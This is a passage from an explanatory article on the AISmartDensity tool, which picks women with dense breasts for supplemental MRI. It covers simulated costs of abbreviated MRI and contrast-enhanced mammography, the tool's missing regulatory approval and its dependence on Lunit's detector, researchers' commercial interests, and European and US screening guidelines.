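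DENSE-2 doesn't test AI selection, but its researchers could run AISmartDensity or a similar tool on the stored mammograms and see whether the scans prevented more interval cancers in women with high scores. That would be a useful independent test, although only among women with density D.

In a study of women with dense breasts that Salim and colleagues cite, abbreviated MRI found 31 cancers per 1,000 examinations, compared with 33 for a full protocol. But 27.8% of the women recalled after the abbreviated scan had cancer, compared with 41% after the full one. That is about 3.6 recalls per cancer instead of 2.4, so extra tests could use up some of the time that a shorter scan saves.

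Li and colleagues used a simulation to compare the costs and benefits of both methods for women with extremely dense breasts. The table shows the results per 10,000 women. The last column gives the extra cost per year of life gained, compared with ordinary mammography.

| Screening method | Breast cancer deaths | Interval cancers | Radiation-induced tumours | Cost per life-year gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
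| Ordinary mammography | 500 | 508 | 20 | – |
| Contrast-enhanced mammography added | 444 | 313 | 39 | €19,600 |
| Abbreviated MRI added | 435 | 289 | 20 | €24,700 |
| Contrast-enhanced mammography alone | 442 | 307 | 31 | €13,400 |
| Abbreviated MRI alone | 429 | 270 | 8 | €17,600 |

Adding contrast-enhanced mammography prevents almost as many deaths as adding abbreviated MRI and costs less per life-year, but it causes more radiation-induced tumours. Using either scan alone, without an ordinary mammogram, gives the best value. That option doesn't suit AISmartDensity, which needs an ordinary mammogram to score, but a programme could use one mammogram to decide which scan a woman has in later rounds.

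In the model, adding abbreviated MRI prevented 65 deaths with 54,856 scans, or about 840 scans per death prevented. A group with more hidden cancer should need fewer scans. However, these deaths are modelled, and the cost per life-year is not directly comparable with the DENSE-based cost per QALY.

### What approval would require

As of December 2026, AISmartDensity is a research tool without regulatory approval for clinical use, according to Gudmundsson. In 2024 it had no approval from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and no CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union. By then its developers had applied for a patent.

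Anyone seeking approval would first have to decide which version of the tool to submit. The published descriptions differ on how it combines its scores and adjusts for age, and a minimum masking score appears only in the registration. Evidence from one version may not hold for another. The cancer signs score uses Lunit's Insight MMG, so a commercial product would need Lunit's cooperation or a replacement detector. An update to Lunit's software could also change which women pass the cut-off.

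The most important missing evidence is how the tool performs on other manufacturers' machines and in other populations. Even a modest change in the images could greatly affect how many women it selects. For example, if the total scores followed a bell curve centred on zero, with 6.9% of women above the cut-off of 1.97, another make of machine that raised every total by 0.6 (0.2 for each of the three models) would put about 15% above it. Lowering every total by 0.6 would leave fewer than 3% above it. Adjusting the cut-off would restore the number of scans, but only a test against later cancers could show whether the tool was still selecting the right women.

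Other researchers can start on some of this work, because Salim and colleagues have published source code and an anonymised set of the mammograms, and offer to share individual scores and outcomes on request. Researchers have already run external tests of commercial cancer detectors. Lee (2025) comments on one such test, by Graham-Knight and colleagues, in *Establishing the Evidence Needed for AI-driven Mammography Screening*.

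Approved tools do not necessarily have better evidence for choosing women for MRI. ProFound AI Risk has FDA clearance, but the study by Zhang and colleagues tested how well it predicted cancer, not whether scanning the women it flagged benefited them. A randomised trial has tested that benefit for AISmartDensity, but only at one hospital and on one make of machine.

DenseBreast-info's *Mammography AI Screening Tools, Comparative Tables* notes that the FDA has approved several commercial tools for grading breast density, which a hospital could use to choose women, and that software can grade density more consistently than radiologists. But the software adds to a clinic's costs, and American insurers do not pay for it separately. Approving a risk score would likewise not settle who pays for the software or for the scans it leads to.

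### Who funded the work and who could profit

Public bodies and charities funded the research. In addition to the funders of the 2026 paper, the Swedish Research Council supported the 2024 work. Strand says grants from the Swedish breast cancer association helped pay for both the AI and the trial. The 2024 paper lists no company among its funders.

Some of the researchers have commercial interests. Strand and Kevin Smith, who helped develop the AI, own shares in ClearScanAI. Strand has also received speaker fees from the drug company Pfizer and from Lunit, whose detector is part of the AI score. The paper does not give the amounts.

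These interests matter more for the economic claims than for the count of late detections, because the economic claims depend more on the researchers' choices. For example, comparing a first MRI with established mammography makes MRI look cheaper than a comparison over several rounds would. The trial had only one round, so this choice was not necessarily improper, but a health service deciding whether to buy the software should have an independent cost-effectiveness analysis.

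### Guidelines and the next studies

European guidance on supplemental MRI is based on breast density. The European Society of Breast Imaging recommends that women with extremely dense breasts (density D) have an MRI at least every four years, and preferably every two to three. Where MRI is not available, the society recommends other supplemental imaging. At least 83% of the women with a high AI score in the 2024 paper would not qualify, because they did not have density D.

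The US Preventive Services Task Force, an advisory panel, concluded in 2024 that there was not enough evidence to weigh the benefits and harms of supplemental MRI for women with dense breasts and a normal mammogram.

Sweden's screening programme still uses mammography alone. To follow the European advice, hospitals would need more scanners and would first have to start recording breast density.

Strand told Gudmundsson that the Karolinska researchers next plan to combine the image score with genetic information to see whether this makes the risk assessment more accurate. Inherited variants could improve the estimate of a woman's long-term risk, but they cannot show whether she has a tumour now. Genetic information may therefore be more useful for deciding how often to scan a woman than for finding cancers that her latest mammogram missed. It would also add a cost, because genetic testing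 requires a sample from each woman, whereas AISmartDensity uses images the hospital already has.
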